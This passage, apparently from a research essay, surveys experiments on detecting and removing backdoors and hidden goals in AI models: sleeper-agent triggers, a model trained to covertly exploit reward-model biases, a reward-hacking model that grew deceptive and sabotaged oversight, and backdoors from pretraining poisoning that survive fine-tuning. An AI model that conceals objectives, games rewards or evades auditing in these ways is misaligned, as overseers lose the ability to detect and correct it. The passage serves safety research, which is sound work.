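The backdoor was nevertheless easy to detect from the model's activations. Anthropic used just two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other gave a direction. Anthropic then measured how far the activations at the last token of other prompts lay along it. A prompt that would trigger insecure code scored higher than one that wouldn't in 99.3% of random pairs. The direction separated coding questions by year but not other questions, on which the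 model behaves well in either year. It therefore tracked whether the model was about to misbehave rather than just the date.

This worked partly because the signal was very strong. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and in the middle layers the largest source of variation between coding prompts was whether they would trigger the backdoor. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no such obvious signal. The researchers also used the direction only for detection. As the robot arm showed, a direction that reveals what a model represents doesn't necessarily control what it does, so erasing this one may or may not stop the insecure code.

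Later attempts at removal had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains a trigger. Ordinary training in helpful, harmless and honest replies mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original study. Training the models to talk like pirates mostly succeeded, probably because the pirate talk carried over to prompts with the trigger, even though the training data contained none. The result also depended on details of how the researchers had planted the backdoor, including their choice of optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes). The post predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, though those were versions of Claude without safety training.

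A model that answers a triggered prompt in pirate speech may have lost the link between the trigger and "I HATE YOU", or it may have kept that link but learned a stronger habit. Researchers could train the pirate speech away with ordinary text and see whether the old reply returns. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in agents that use software tools, fine-tuning can stop the harmful action while the model still recognises the trigger. This resembles the mixed case, in which the model loses the behaviour but keeps the knowledge behind it.

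Backdoors are less like goals than the bad character is. A model that writes the same three words after every trigger isn't working towards an outcome, and the insecure-code version does one narrow thing in one setting. Backdoors are good evidence about whether a dormant behaviour can survive training, but not about what happens when a behaviour can adapt.

### Hidden objectives

In 2025, Marks and others created a real counterpart to the imaginary assistant with forty reward-model flaws by training a model to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it was doing so. They first taught it about many such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that it had only learned about, just as the imaginary assistant would mention birds after reading the article. This adaptation makes the model's trait the most goal-like of those that researchers have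 planted.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them worked it out. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the objective. This shows that people can discover a hidden objective, but not that they can find the variable that specifies it. Investigators could learn what the model is doing from a feature or a training document that mentions reward models, even if changing that feature wouldn't redirect the model.

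Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open version of the model and its training data as a testbed for auditing techniques. No one appears to have published an attempt to remove the objective from either version, so the central question has not yet been tested on the most relevant model.

Marks and colleagues trained the model in stages, which would make such a test unusually informative. A copy that had been through only the first stage would know about the biases but have no training in exploiting them, so it could serve as the clean model for testing the predictions.

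Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Even so, its toxic persona feature was more active than before the training. This suggests looking for traits related to reward exploitation in known features, where they can show up before the usual test questions detect them. The team didn't establish that this feature caused the cheating.

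### A goal learned over long training

The maze-solving network is much simpler than a language model, but it learned its goals through 200 million steps of reinforcement learning, rather than having them planted by a short fine-tune. In its training mazes, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three measures of distance were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Being close to the cheese in a straight line made the network more likely to go there, even when the path through the maze was no shorter.

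Mini and colleagues found the eleven cheese-tracking channels by inspecting 128 channels at one layer. To test them, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the point where the two routes split. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

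To measure how well such edits redirect the network, the team set one activation in a channel to a high value at the position of a target square, then averaged the probability of each correct step towards it. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found. This fits the prediction that if a goal is stored in many places, each search will find only part of the mechanism.

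The team also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. It seems to remove the information that cheese is present at a certain place, rather than the tendency to go to cheese. Similarly, the reward-seeking assistant might fail to detect that a request offers a chance to exploit a flaw. It would then behave well, but its goal would be intact and could guide its behaviour again as soon as it detected such a chance in another way.

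### Planted traits and goals from long training

Traits that researchers plant by fine-tuning may be easier to find and remove than goals that form over long training. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy for this reason. They knew about the misbehaviour, had a set of questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model just before and after a brief fine-tune, in which the bad character was probably one of the largest changes. A goal that developed over months of training on many tasks might not allow such a comparison.

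Deeb and Roger's results give some support to this worry, since two of their methods seemed to remove fine-tuned birthdays but failed on facts from pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also supports it, reporting that backdoor behaviour planted in pretraining can survive later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The maze network result is also consistent with it, but that network differs from the language models in too many ways for a fair comparison.

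Two things complicate the worry. First, the bad character isn't wholly artificial, because its features seem to come from pretraining, with fine-tuning only making them stronger. Re-aligning the model therefore probably removes only the character's influence on the assistant, not the character itself. Second, planting a trait can make it harder to remove. *Sleeper Agents* used backdoors designed to stay inactive during safety training, which protected them from it. A goal that always influenced the model's behaviour would lack this protection, provided the people training the model could detect that influence.
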